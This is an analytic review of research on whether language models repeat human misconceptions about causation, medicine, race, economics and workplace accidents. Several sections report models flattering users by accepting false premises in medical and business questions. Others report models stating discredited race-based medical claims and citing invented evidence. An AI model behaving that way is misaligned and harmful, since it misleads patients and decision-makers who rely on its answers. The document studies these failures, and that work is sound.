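Adults tend to assume that one cause is enough, especially when they only watch someone else's tests. This resembles the common habit of crediting one cause when several were at work. Most of the models showed the same bias, often more strongly. An earlier study also found it in language-model agents, and *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes it as mirroring the bias of human adults.

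But the second rule is also harder to discover. If the machine switches on with only object A, A is a nexiom and enough by itself. If it switches on with A and B together, the cause could be A, B or the combination. A model that reasoned poorly would do worse on the second rule even if it had not learned any human habits.

GPT-5, the strongest model tested, solved 22 of 24 games under the harder rule, a clearly better rate than the average person's. Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models generally did worse than the top human players, but they counted only people who got everything right as top players. With only 24 games per rule, the exact figures are uncertain. Still, an advanced model can clearly infer a cause from cases without much of the human bias, at least when it can choose its own tests.

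### When the user wants advice

Nobody seems to have repeated the drug-rating experiment on models released in 2026. The closest recent study, *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026), used six business scenarios about adopting AI to test whether models point out that evidence is too weak to show a cause. In one, firms using AI agents held fewer meetings, but they might have adopted the agents because they already wanted fewer meetings.

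Okumura presented each scenario with two prompts. One asked for an academic examination of the causal relationships, and the other asked for advice that a manager could use in a meeting. A response passed if it named a specific problem with the evidence, such as reverse causation or a missing control group. The last column shows the pass rate after Okumura replied to the advice with "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." That test used a separate run, in which the advice passed about as rarely before this follow-up.

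| Model | Academic question | Request for advice | Advice after the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 73% |

Almost all the cautious advice came from one scenario, in which the user asked how to judge whether to adopt AI. In the other five scenarios, the user wanted a recommendation or help explaining one, and only 1 of 200 responses passed.

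The models could recognise weak evidence, so their failures were not due to missing knowledge. The failures also don't show that the models believed the causal claims. A model helping a manager present a proposal may leave out doubts it would raise if asked, just as a model asked for a catchy headline may leave out the word "correlation". The effect on the manager is still much the same as if the model had believed the claims.

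The academic prompt explicitly asked about causes, which makes the contrast between the two prompts less surprising. The scoring was also strict, since general advice to be careful didn't count. Claude Opus 4.7 scored all the responses, including its own. Okumura checked 50 of them without seeing those scores and agreed on 90%, but all 50 were Opus's own advice. The study also had no comparison group of human consultants, who might leave out the same caveats when a client asks for help with a presentation.

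## Medical and health misconceptions

People who want health advice rarely ask whether their beliefs are true. A patient who blames chemotherapy for a sore knee asks when the pain will end. In the same way, a teacher who believes in learning styles asks for materials for "visual learners". Models often reject such a belief when asked about it directly, yet answer the practical question as if the belief were true. In Okumura's business scenarios, models similarly identified weak evidence when asked about it but did not mention the weakness in their advice.

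### Myths about the brain and learning

In *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior*, Richter, Spitzer and colleagues (2025) measured this gap by giving each model the same 20 popular myths about the brain and learning in four forms. The myths included the claims that sugary snacks make children less attentive and that classical music improves their reasoning. Each model received each myth 14 times in each form. The table shows how often the models accepted the myth or let it pass.

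| Form | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement to mark as correct or incorrect | 27% | 26% | 26% |
| Teacher's question that assumes the myth | 65% | 66% | 51% |
| Same question, plus a request for scientific evidence | 56% | 64% | 36% |
| Same question, plus an instruction to correct unsupported assumptions | 24% | 21% | 14% |

In most earlier surveys, educators accepted between 40% and 60% of such statements. The models therefore did better than educators on bare statements, but they lost most or all of that lead when a teacher's question assumed the myth. The comparison is a little unfair because nobody gave the teachers' questions to people, and a colleague asked for visual materials might also provide them without challenging the myth.

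An inherited belief can't explain the jump between the first two rows, since the models and myths were the same. Richter and colleagues attribute the jump to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Excels at Spotting Brain Myths*, all three models suggested materials for visual learners without mentioning that the evidence is against learning styles. But a model with no tendency to agree could also do this if it carried out the request without checking its premise.

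The instruction to correct false assumptions worked well, but the test could not show whether it also made models object to true ones. Every teacher's question in the study contained a false assumption, so a model that objected to everything would have had a perfect score.

Errors on the bare statements are better candidates for inherited misconceptions, because those prompts contained no user opinion. All three models consistently accepted the claim that exercises for coordinating movement and perception can improve literacy. However, some of the 20 items are debatable. For example, the list of myths includes the statement that stimulating environments improve the brains of pre-school children, but agreeing with it could be reasonable.

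### How Cancer-Myth chose its questions

In *Cancer-Myth*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem in questions from cancer patients. They first asked three cancer physicians to rate answers to 25 real questions from the website of CancerCare, a support organisation. The physicians gave GPT-4-Turbo an average of 4.13 out of 5 and the site's social workers 3.20, but they noticed that models often did not correct patients' mistaken beliefs. In one example, a woman with advanced lymphoma had heard from companions that she would get no treatment. The model described palliative care, although advanced lymphoma is sometimes curable.

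The researchers then built a larger set of such questions.

1. They searched for myths about the treatment of 127 types of cancer and collected 994, each with a correction and a source.
2. For each myth, a model wrote three patient questions that took something false for granted, and then answered them.
3. GPT-4o acted as a *verifier* and scored each answer 1 if it fully corrected the false assumption, 0 if it did so partly or vaguely, and −1 if it missed it. Only questions whose answers scored −1 became candidates, and some of them served as examples for writing more hard questions.
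4. The researchers did this with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in turn, which produced 1,692 candidates, including two written by hand.
5. They selected 888 of these to balance the types of myth, and physicians reviewed them. The physicians approved 585, found no false assumption in 150, and rejected 153 because the proposed correction was unsound or missed the point.

The physicians' review was essential. In 17% of the supposed failures they examined, there was no false assumption for the model to correct.

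On the final 585 questions, GPT-5 fully corrected the false assumption 42.1% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 41.4%, Claude 4 Sonnet 40.0% and GPT-4o 5.8%. In the paper's first version, which tested older models, none exceeded 30%. A system in which several copies of GPT-4o played doctors and discussed the case did even worse than GPT-4o alone, perhaps because role-play makes models more likely to continue from the premise they are given.

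Like TruthfulQA scores, these figures are not everyday error rates, because the researchers kept only questions that a model had already failed. If each model's run produced three candidate questions for each of the 994 myths, or 2,982 in total, GPT-4o completely missed the false assumption in about 29% of its questions (868), Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 14% (429) and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 13% (393). Even these rates probably overstate errors in ordinary use, since the questions were written to be difficult and some had no false assumption.

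The newer models' scores are more informative, because GPT-5 was not used to choose the questions and still failed to fully correct most of the assumptions. But older models had failed on these questions, and the same kinds of question may also be hard for newer models.

#### Whether the models knew better

*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) tested more directly whether models can identify the false assumptions they fail to correct, by taking assumptions out of Cancer-Myth questions and asking models whether they were true. Without outside sources, Gemini 3 Flash correctly rejected 93 of 100 false assumptions but accepted only 38 of 116 true ones. Because it called most assumptions false whether or not they were, its correct rejections are weak evidence that it could tell which ones were false.

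The true assumptions came from the 150 questions in which physicians had found nothing false. A model had already flagged these as suspicious, so they were probably harder than most true statements. On simple facts about people and places, the same model accepted 74% of the true statements. Still, as with Koopman and Zuccon's psychology myths, a high score is weak evidence of knowledge when every item is false. Richter and colleagues included true statements about the brain, and their models accepted at least 83% of them, which strengthens their case for a gap between knowledge and advice.

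Cancer-Myth is also a weaker test of causal beliefs than its name suggests. Only 12% of the questions are about a symptom blamed on the wrong cause. Another 18% are based on the assumption that a treatment always has a certain side effect, such as a permanent colostomy bag after bowel cancer. Most of the others are about which treatments exist, risks, or screening. GPT-5's lead over other models came mainly from three categories, one of which was symptoms blamed on the wrong cause.

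#### The cost of more corrections

Zhu and colleagues tried to fix the problem with GEPA, a method that automatically rewrites a model's instructions to improve its score. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success on questions with a false assumption rose from 41% to 88% (the paper's text gives 80%). Its accuracy on the 150 questions without a false assumption fell from 96% to 68%, because it objected to valid assumptions.

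Whether that is a good trade depends on how many questions contain a false assumption. Wang and colleagues read 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found false assumptions in about 13%. If that share applied here, overall accuracy would be

- original instructions: 0.13 × 41% + 0.87 × 96% = 89%
- rewritten instructions: 0.13 × 88% + 0.87 × 68% = 71%.

The rewritten instructions would reduce the total number of mistakes only if more than 37% of questions contained a false assumption. This calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but they often aren't. An unnecessary correction may annoy a patient, while a missed one could lead someone with treatable lymphoma to give up on treatment. Wang and colleagues also note that false assumptions may be more common in medical questions than in chatbot conversations generally.

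### Questions from real patients

For *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) used posts from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer the public, rather than questions written for the study. They started with 33,090 question-and-answer pairs from 2013 to 2022. For each pair, GPT-5 summarised the question the patient asked and the question the clinician seemed to answer. If the two differed substantially, GPT-5 listed the beliefs the clinician had corrected. This produced 1,103 cases. A physician checked 300 of them and found problems with 7, and found one missed case among 60 pairs that GPT-5 had excluded.

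In one example based on this kind of post, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin has stubbed her toe, which is now red, and asks how to remove a splinter. A clinician would send her to be examined, because foot infections can be dangerous for people with diabetes. GPT-5 warned her about this but still explained how to deal with the splinter.

The researchers gave 100 of the questions to five models and scored each answer in two ways. The first column shows how often the model corrected at least one false assumption. The other two show how often it still gave the advice the clinician had avoided, first without and then with a list of the patient's false assumptions in the prompt.

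| Model | Corrected an assumption | Gave the advice anyway | Gave it despite the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% | 33% |
| MedGemma 27B | 71% | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 72% | 80% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 74% | 39% |

GPT-5's first two figures add up to 161%, so at least 61 of its 100 answers must have done both. The correction could also be easy to miss. Physicians read ten GPT-5 answers that included a correction, and in three of them the correction took up 5% of the text or less.

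The last column is the best evidence here against inheritance as the main explanation. GPT-5 was given a list of the false assumptions and still gave the advice in 60% of cases, so ignorance or a mistaken belief can't explain most of its failures. Sambara and colleagues suggest that training rewards models for answering the question as asked. The list made a bigger difference for Claude, which suggests that some of its failures came from not recognising the problem, although the list may also have worked as a hint to be careful.

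Language models could hardly have inherited many of these errors from human writing. For example, someone who finds a lump under their arm, wrongly assumes it is lymphoma, and asks about treatments has a false belief about their own body that thousands of other people have not written down.

The study can show that models respond differently from the clinicians in its dataset, but not that models are worse than clinicians in general. Every question is in the set because a clinician declined to answer it as asked, so clinicians would score perfectly by construction. Nobody has checked how often other clinicians would have done the same, or how often clinicians on the forum let a false assumption pass. The study also did not test whether models correct patients who are right.

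#### When the conversation continues

Patients often ask follow-up questions, and models seem to get worse at correcting false assumptions as the conversation continues. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Misconceptions in Multi-Turn Medical Conversations* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) used 2,437 conversations between patients and physicians, also from AskDocs. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku corrected about 85% of false assumptions in the opening questions, but only about half within two follow-ups.

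Later questions may be harder, so the researchers also replaced the models' earlier answers with the physicians'. They kept everything else the same, according to *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a paper on the same dataset. The models did better with the physicians' answers, though still not perfectly, and Munnangi and Savage conclude that much of the decline comes from models building on their own mistakes. A model that fails to correct a myth once is then more likely to fail again, whatever its training text contains about the myth.

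### One patient's question

One question in Cancer-Myth comes from a patient who was diagnosed with breast cancer five years ago and had six rounds of chemotherapy. The patient still has severe knee pain and asks, "When will this chemotherapy pain end?"

A good answer would explain that the pain may have another cause, such as arthritis or an injury, instead of giving the usual duration of chemotherapy pain. It might also include a question about other cancer drugs, since many breast cancer patients take hormone-blocking drugs for years and some of these often cause joint pain. It shouldn't rule out chemotherapy, because some after-effects last for years. It would also suggest that a doctor examine the knee.

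A model that gives the bad answer may have inherited the belief that lasting pain after chemotherapy comes from the chemotherapy, or it may be going along with the patient. A tester could try three other questions to distinguish between these explanations.

| Question | What a bad answer would suggest |
|---|---|
| "I had chemotherapy five years ago and now have severe knee pain. What could be causing it?" | If the model blames chemotherapy without being prompted to, it probably isn't just agreeing with the patient |
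| "Is severe knee pain five years after chemotherapy usually caused by the chemotherapy?" | If the model says yes, it lacks the correct information or doesn't use it |
| "I had a mammogram five years ago. When will this mammogram knee pain end?" | If the model gives a date, it probably accepts whatever the patient assumes |

The explanations can also combine. Suppose that, over many attempts, the model blames chemotherapy in 70% of its answers to the original question and 30% of its answers to the first question in the table. The patient's wording would then account for about 40 percentage points. The other 30 would come from something else, such as an inherited belief or a general tendency to treat whatever came first as the cause. To separate those two, the tester could replace chemotherapy with an invented drug, like the brellin drops described earlier.

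### False beliefs about race that some clinicians share

Some false medical beliefs are common among the people who might check a model's answers. The American Hospital Association reported that in a 2016 study by Hoffman and colleagues, half of the white medical students and residents rated at least one of 11 false statements about biological differences between Black and white people as possibly, probably or definitely true. Among white lay people, 73% did so. According to *Misunderstanding of race as biology has deep negative biological and social consequences* (Lujan and DiCarlo, 2024), 40% of the study's first- and second-year medical students believed that Black people have thicker skin.

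For *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (2023), Omiye, Lester and colleagues asked ChatGPT, GPT-4, Bard and Claude nine questions five times each to look for similar beliefs. Every model gave some answers based on discredited ideas about race. All four gave answers describing racial differences in skin thickness that don't exist. GPT-4 correctly answered every time that pain thresholds don't differ by race, while some of Claude's answers included a biological difference. None of the answers included the claim that white people have larger brains.

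The kidney question gives the best evidence of inheritance. When asked how to calculate eGFR, a standard estimate of kidney function, both OpenAI models sometimes recommended adjusting for race and justified this with false claims about Black people's muscle mass. The user had not mentioned race, so the models could not have been agreeing with the user. But adjusting for race was standard medical practice until recently, so the models could have learned it from textbooks rather than from folk beliefs. The models also invented some equations, which looks more like missing knowledge than inheritance.

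The skin question gives less clear evidence because its reference to "differences" implied that there were some. The models made racial adjustments to lung capacity only when the question mentioned a Black patient. The mention of race may have triggered an inherited belief, or the models may have used the detail because the user seemed to consider it relevant.

*Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race* (Deb and Rodman, 2024) gave models the questionnaire from the 2016 study. On average, Gemini Pro accepted 24% of the false statements, GPT-4 accepted 9%, and the medical trainees accepted 12%. The trainees' average is compatible with half of them accepting at least one false statement. However, the prompts included the age, sex and medical school year of individual trainees, so the models may have been predicting what such a person would say. That would show knowledge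 of the beliefs rather than inheritance of them.

Neither the models nor the trainees rated Black patients' pain lower overall. Across all raters combined, those who accepted more false statements were less likely to give Black patients a high pain rating. The study found no sign that this link differed between models and people, but its estimate for GPT-4 was far too imprecise to rule out a difference.

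More recent models have done well on tests of bias in how they treat patients. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models in 24 configurations, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They varied the race and sex of otherwise identical patients, either stating them or only suggesting them through a name, in case explicit labels made the models more careful. In every comparison, the results ruled out a difference in pain ratings of a full point on a ten-point scale. They found no reliable difference in opioid decisions, but part of the study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points.

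This is encouraging, especially since an earlier study found differences in treatment by race and gender in GPT-2 and GPT-3. But Young and Matthews didn't ask the models about skin or nerve endings. A model could rate two patients' pain equally and still give a medical student the wrong answer about skin thickness, much as the models in Deb and Rodman's study accepted some false statements without rating Black patients' pain lower overall.

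## Misconceptions about the economy

Popular beliefs about the economy are harder to test than those about medicine. Economists can rarely run trials, and they disagree on some subjects. But in several surveys, economists and the public have answered the same questions, and their answers help identify claims that many people accept and most economists reject.

### Jobs, rents and "Buy American"

*Folk-economic beliefs* (Boyer and Petersen, 2017) describes widespread beliefs about the economy among people with no training in economics. One of its eight examples is the belief that immigrants "steal" jobs. This belief assumes that an economy has a fixed number of jobs, so that each one an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. Economists reject that assumption because immigrants who work also spend money on food, rent and haircuts, which creates work for other people, and because employers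 who can find staff may expand. Some workers may still lose out, especially those who compete directly with new arrivals, and economists disagree about how much.

Boyer and Petersen also list the belief that price controls work as intended. On this view, a city that limits rents will have more affordable housing. Most economists expect owners and builders to react, because lower rents make letting less profitable. Some owners sell their flats or spend less on repairs, and developers may build fewer rental flats. Tenants who already have a flat gain from the limit, but people looking for one have fewer to choose from.

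Many people also doubt that building more homes makes housing cheaper. *The Folk Economics of Housing* (Elmendorf, Nall and Oklobdzija, 2025) reports three surveys of American city and suburban residents, in which only a minority expected a large increase in a region's housing supply to lower prices or rents. An earlier version, *Folk Economics and the Persistence of Political Opposition to New Housing* (Nall, Elmendorf and Oklobdzija, 2024), puts the share at 30% to 40%, although the same people understood supply and demand well enough in other markets. Large majorities in both parties supported price controls.

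Experts and the public also disagree widely on other subjects. *Economic Experts versus Average Americans* (Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) compared the views of economists at leading US universities with those of a representative sample of the public. Their answers differed by 35 percentage points on average. According to Chicago Booth's *Economists versus everyone else*, about three in four members of the public said that a "Buy American" policy was good for manufacturing employment, but only 11% of the economists agreed.

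The gap was largest on the questions where economists agreed most, so disagreement among economists can't explain it. However, some people may have been answering a slightly different question. Sapienza and Zingales suggest that people doubt the assumptions economists leave unstated. Someone who says a trade deal made Americans poorer may be thinking of a town that lost its factory, while an economist is thinking of the national average.

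Boyer and Petersen point out that people without training in economics arrive at the same few beliefs about the economy. Ignorance alone should produce vague or scattered opinions, as it does about quantum mechanics. The shared beliefs therefore resemble the coherent errors Krestnikov studied, which small models learned as readily as correct rules when both were equally common.

### Where economists disagree

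A test of economic reasoning can easily count one side of a real dispute as the truth, as with the minimum wage. *EconNLI* (Guo and Yang, 2024) presents a test built from sentences in Wikipedia. One answer it treats as correct is that minimum wage laws cause unemployment by raising the cost of low-skilled workers above the market level. That follows from the simplest textbook model of a labour market, but studies of actual increases have reached different results.

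Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this problem in *EconCausal* by asking about particular settings. Their benchmark contains 10,490 causal findings from 2,595 papers in leading economics and finance journals. GPT-5 mini extracted the findings, and other models filtered them. Each question describes a setting, a cause and an outcome, and the model being tested must predict whether the paper reported an increase, a decrease, no significant effect or mixed effects. The correct answer to a question about a minimum wage rise can therefore differ between places.

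The drawback of this design is that the correct answer is a single paper's result, which even an expert may not expect. Three economists who tried ten questions of each type were worse than the average closed model (one whose developer does not release it for download) at predicting individual findings. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a wrong answer on EconCausal need not resemble a lay person's mistake.

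The models were especially poor at predicting that a study had found no significant effect, with an accuracy of 19%. A simpler explanation than the illusion of causality is that the models have learned that published papers mostly report effects. A model that has learned this will rarely predict a null result and will usually be right. A statistically insignificant result also doesn't show that the effect is zero.

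Models also relied too heavily on findings from other settings. In one example, they were told that higher subsidies led more people to take up insurance in Jiangxi, China, and were asked about a subsidised health insurance scheme in the US. When two such studies had found different kinds of effect, models were right about the second only 44% of the time. They did 11.5 percentage points better without the first study's result. A model could make a similar mistake with a finding that appears often in its training text.

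### Twenty models on contested findings

*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) used the same 10,490 findings to test whether models favour one side of economic debates.

1. They asked four language models what effect each of two views would predict for every finding. The *intervention-oriented* view favours government action to correct market failures and reduce inequality. The *market-oriented* view favours free markets and limited government. The four models did not see the published results.
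2. A majority vote settled each view's prediction. The two views predicted different effects for 1,056 findings, about 10% of the total, which the researchers call *contested*.
3. In 878 of these, the published result matched one of the two predictions. It matched the intervention-oriented view in 507 cases and the market-oriented view in 371.
4. They then asked 20 models to predict the published results and compared their accuracy on the 507 and the 371.

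Two economics professors checked 126 of the classifications and accepted 94% and 98% of them.

| Type of finding | Accuracy of 13 closed models | Accuracy of 7 open models |
|---|---|---|
| Not contested | 74.5% | 63.8% |
| All contested | 60.8% | 51.7% |
| Result matches the intervention-oriented view | 72.5% | 66.1% |
| Result matches the market-oriented view | 64.1% | 51.9% |

(Accuracy on all contested findings is lower than on either group below it because it includes 178 findings that matched neither view.)

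Models were therefore more accurate when the result favoured intervention, by 8.5 percentage points for closed models (before rounding) and 14.2 for open ones. Of the 20 models, 17 showed this gap, which was largest for Qwen 3 8B (20.3 points). The other three were more accurate on market-oriented results, Claude Opus 4.6 by 3.3 points, Claude Sonnet 4.6 by only 0.9 and Gemini 3 Flash by only 0.4.

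The market-oriented results might have been harder to predict. To check this, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate the difficulty of each question, then matched 352 questions from each side by subject and difficulty. The average gap across all 20 models fell only from 10.5 to 9.5 points, and the same 17 models still showed it. This check depends on the judgement of GPT-5 mini, which was one of the models with a gap. Models are also better at predicting increases than decreases, but adjusting for the direction of the result removed only about a tenth of the remaining difference.

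The researchers also measured the direction of the errors. They counted the wrong answers that matched the intervention-oriented view, subtracted those that matched the market-oriented view, and divided by the total number of errors. A score of zero means the errors lean neither way. Closed models averaged +2.3% and open models +7.3%, and 15 of the 20 models had a positive score. Opus 4.6 scored −10.2%, which means its errors leaned toward the market-oriented view.

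Five variations of the prompt left the gap in place, and adding an example that favoured one side did not reliably remove it.

### Are these folk beliefs?

The gap in accuracy is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because the published results themselves favoured intervention 58% of the time. Suppose a model knows the answers to half of the 878 questions. It guesses the rest, choosing the intervention-oriented answer 58% of the time to match the literature. Its accuracy would be

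- results that favour intervention: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.58 = 79%
- results that favour the market: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.42 = 71%.

This imaginary model has a gap of 8 points, close to the closed models' 8.5, even though it has no misconceptions about the economy. A weaker model that had learned only a fifth of the answers would have a gap of about 13 points, which may partly explain why the open models had a larger gap. Matching the questions by difficulty would not remove the gap, because the model would still guess in the same proportions.

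But the imaginary model would make about 107 errors in each direction, so its error score would be almost zero. The real models' positive scores are therefore better evidence of a lean than their accuracy gaps are, though the average lean is small for closed models. Across all 20 models, 59.5% of the predictions that matched either view were intervention-oriented, slightly more than the 57.7% of published results.

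The economics literature may itself be biased. Lee and colleagues note that researchers choose which questions to study and that some results are easier to publish than others. If so, a model that matched the literature perfectly would inherit a bias from economists rather than from the public.

Some of the lean may come from instruction tuning, a form of post-training, though the evidence here is from only two Qwen models. After pretraining, both already had an accuracy gap of 10 to 12 points, but their errors hardly leaned either way (error scores of −2.0% and +1.9%). After instruction tuning, the gaps grew to 16 and 20 points and the error scores rose to +9.6% and +16.9%. Raters who shared a popular belief could have caused this change, but so could many other features of the training.

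Political preference is another possible explanation. *Left Leaning Models* (2025) reports that models lean left when they evaluate economic policy, based on a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a choice at once to find out which ones matter. A preference for a policy is different from a false belief about its effects, but in a model one could easily influence the other.

The results by subject also fit poorly with the idea that models inherit folk misconceptions. The gap was 20.2 points for healthcare and 14.7 for welfare, but only 1.0 for trade. The public and economists disagree sharply about trade, as the "Buy American" question shows, and the popular view supports intervention. If models had absorbed that view, they should have done badly on results that favour open trade. However, only 38 of the findings concerned trade, so this is weak evidence at most.

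#### What a survey of the public would add

Neither of the study's two labels records what ordinary people believe. DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) lists six popular misconceptions, some supporting one side and some the other. Of the 2,414 Americans they surveyed, 93% held at least one of them.

| Popular belief | Side it tends to support |
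|---|---|
| Rent limits improve the amount and quality of affordable housing | Intervention |
| Buying American products makes the country wealthier | Intervention |
| Trade deficits are bad because factories shrink and jobs leave | Intervention |
| Tax cuts pay for themselves | Market |
| The government should cut spending in hard times, as a household must | Market |
| Each job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen | Neither clearly |

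The second column is a rough judgement and does not come from the survey. (The belief about government spending is also partly about what governments *should* do, so evidence alone can't refute it.)

The beliefs about rent limits and tax cuts would be useful to test together. A model that had inherited popular beliefs should tend to accept both, while one that merely leaned towards intervention should accept the first and reject the second. A tester could apply the same idea to the 878 contested findings by asking a representative sample of people to predict each result. The most informative findings would be those where the popular answer is wrong and market-oriented, because the two kinds of model should then make different errors.

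The survey would also need to measure how firmly people hold each belief. Elmendorf and colleagues found that people held weak beliefs about housing supply and changed them when asked again, but consistently blamed developers and landlords for high prices. A model is more likely to have read many statements of the second belief than of the first. As in the earlier test design, the tester should ask models both for their own answer and for what most people think. Nguyen and colleagues found that models' answers to those two questions differed in only about 10% of cases, so the test would need many items.

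### Food prices and inflation

People tend to judge inflation by the prices they see most often, especially food. Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025), in *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, tested whether a language model does the same. They gave GPT-3.5 the age, income, housing and other details of people who had answered a Bank of England survey, and told it to pretend to be each of them. The prompt also listed recent price rises, which for February 2023 were 17% for food, 9.8% for restaurants, 88% for energy and 5% for everything else. They then asked the model how much prices had risen overall.

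The model's training text ended in September 2021, before UK inflation surged, so it should not have contained the answer. At the model's least random setting, its estimates averaged 10.8%. The real respondents' estimates averaged 8.6%, and the official figure was 9.2%.

The researchers then changed one price at a time to see how strongly the model reacted. Food and restaurants make up about 17% of the official price index, so when their prices rise by an extra percentage point, overall inflation should rise by about 0.17 points. The model's estimate rose by 0.68 points, four times as much. The model also overreacted to energy prices, by a factor of 3.6, but gave all other prices about the right weight once they were rising by more than 2%.

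These three reactions can't all be right, because they add up to 1.6 points. If every price rose by one extra point, inflation would rise by only one point. Anesti and colleagues conclude that the model had no consistent understanding of how an inflation figure is put together.

People also overreact to food prices. Their answers rise by about 0.3 points for each extra point of food inflation, according to a rough estimate from past surveys. So the model's answers showed the same error to a greater degree, although the two figures come from different methods.

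A second comparison gave the opposite result. After adjusting for income and other differences, respondents aged 65 to 75 thought inflation was 4.9 points higher than those aged 16 to 24 did. According to official figures, the older group had actually experienced slightly lower inflation. The model's estimate of the difference was 0.5 points, much closer to the truth. Anesti and colleagues suggest that older people's views may reflect the high inflation they have lived through. If so, a model is less likely to inherit this kind of error, because it comes from experience.

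Both results are hard to interpret because the model was told to play a survey respondent. As in Deb and Rodman's study of medical trainees, it may have been predicting what such a person would say. GPT-3.5 is also an old model. Later GPT models, including some with the same official cut-off date, tended to give higher estimates of current inflation when given no price information. The researchers suspect that these models learned of the surge through later training with human feedback. If so, the models learned about the economy from their users or raters, although what they learned was true.

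### Arguing against popular beliefs

Models can also argue effectively against economic misconceptions. DiGiuseppe and Robison had 2,144 Americans each discuss one of their own misconceptions with GPT-4.1. The model wrote three replies and was told to persuade the person of the view most academic economists hold, without making up evidence.

Among participants who were told nothing about the model beforehand, agreement with the misconception fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Of this group, 34.4% gave up the belief completely or switched to the economists' view. By contrast, Sapienza and Zingales found that simply telling people what experts thought had little effect.

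Some of this change may be regression to the mean, since the researchers chose people who had just agreed at least moderately with a misconception. They included no group that answered twice without discussing the belief, and they did not check whether the change lasted.

The comparison between groups is more reliable. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data was biased against their party and saw a photo of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the opposing party. Their agreement fell by 0.86 points, 28% less than in the group without a warning. They also wrote more and argued back more. If the whole effect had been regression to the mean, the warning should have made little difference, so the arguments probably changed some minds.

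The experiment shows that GPT-4.1 can correct these beliefs when told to, but not that it would do so without being told. The prompt included both possible answers and the one the person had chosen, so the model could infer which view to defend even if it was unsure what economists thought. A user who asks which rent limit would create the most affordable flats gives no such hint. Richter and colleagues' results on brain myths suggest that models would correct far fewer people who asked this way.

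A correction can also replace one error with another. *Think Like a Person Before Responding* (2025) asked models to reply to hateful messages, including "Migrants steal our jobs." The replies it prints reject the claim, mostly by saying that migrants take hard-to-fill jobs and contribute to growth. But one cites unnamed studies to claim that for every job a migrant takes, they create one or two more for locals. That reply still treats each migrant's effect on jobs as fixed, when it depends on who arrives, what work they do and how the local economy is doing.

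## Mistaken explanations of accidents in safety practice

Most economists reject the popular beliefs about rents and trade, so a model can learn corrections from their writing. In workplace safety, some practitioners hold the misconceptions themselves and repeat them in textbooks, training courses and accident reports. Giving professional writing more weight than social media would therefore do little to keep a model from learning these errors.

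The best-known examples come from Herbert William Heinrich, who worked for the Travelers Insurance Company and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. He claimed that unsafe acts cause 88% of workplace accidents, that unsafe machines or conditions cause 10%, and that the other 2% are unpreventable. He also estimated that out of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety staff usually draw this ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

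According to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, Heinrich reviewed 75,000 cases, 12,000 from insurance records and 63,000 from plant managers. Nobody can check them, because the original files no longer exist.

### One cause per accident

Heinrich's 88% figure depends on how he counted causes. Manuele (2011) points out in *Reviewing Heinrich* that Heinrich blamed each accident on either an unsafe act or a mechanical condition, never both. Heinrich also advised choosing the nearest cause that was easiest to prevent, which will often be the last thing the worker did.

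When an accident has more than one cause, the rule for choosing which to blame can greatly change the statistics. A study of 91,773 injuries reported in Pennsylvania in 1953 found a hazardous physical condition behind 92% of the nonfatal ones and an unsafe act behind 93%, so at least 85% involved both. Someone who blamed the unsafe act whenever there was one would attribute 93% of these nonfatal injuries to unsafe acts, while someone who blamed the condition whenever there was one would attribute at most 8% to them.

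Heinrich's records were also a poor source on the causes of accidents. Manuele found that insurance claims rarely include causes, and that about 80% of more than 1,700 investigation reports from other companies covered them inadequately. Judith Erickson, a safety consultant, told Safety+Health that some of the supervisors who contributed to Heinrich's data "had a stake in blaming the employee".

Critics often prefer a rule associated with the statistician W. Edwards Deming, which attributes 85% of problems to the system that managers control and 15% to workers. Manuele reached a similar conclusion from the 1,700 reports, though he judged most of them inadequate. But this rule also assigns separate percentages to causes that act together.

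Heinrich's defenders argue that critics take the numbers too literally. Bob LoMastro, a safety trainer, told Safety+Health that a worker who acts unsafely may have had poor training or the wrong tools. Heinrich also wrote that managers are best placed to prevent accidents and should take responsibility for preventing them. These points are a fair defence of Heinrich but a weaker one of the 88% figure, which still directs attention to workers. Even Krause, a prominent advocate of changing workers' behaviour, withdrew a similar claim in 2005 and called the division between behaviour and equipment potentially harmful.

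### What the triangle can predict

Heinrich's description of the triangle changed between editions without explanation. In the first, all 330 accidents had the same cause. In the second, they were of the same kind, and in the third they also involved the same person. Only the fourth edition, published 28 years after the first, mentioned a study of over 5,000 cases. Manuele doubts that suitable data ever existed, because the data would have had to include more than 4,500 accidents that hurt nobody, and companies rarely keep files on such accidents.

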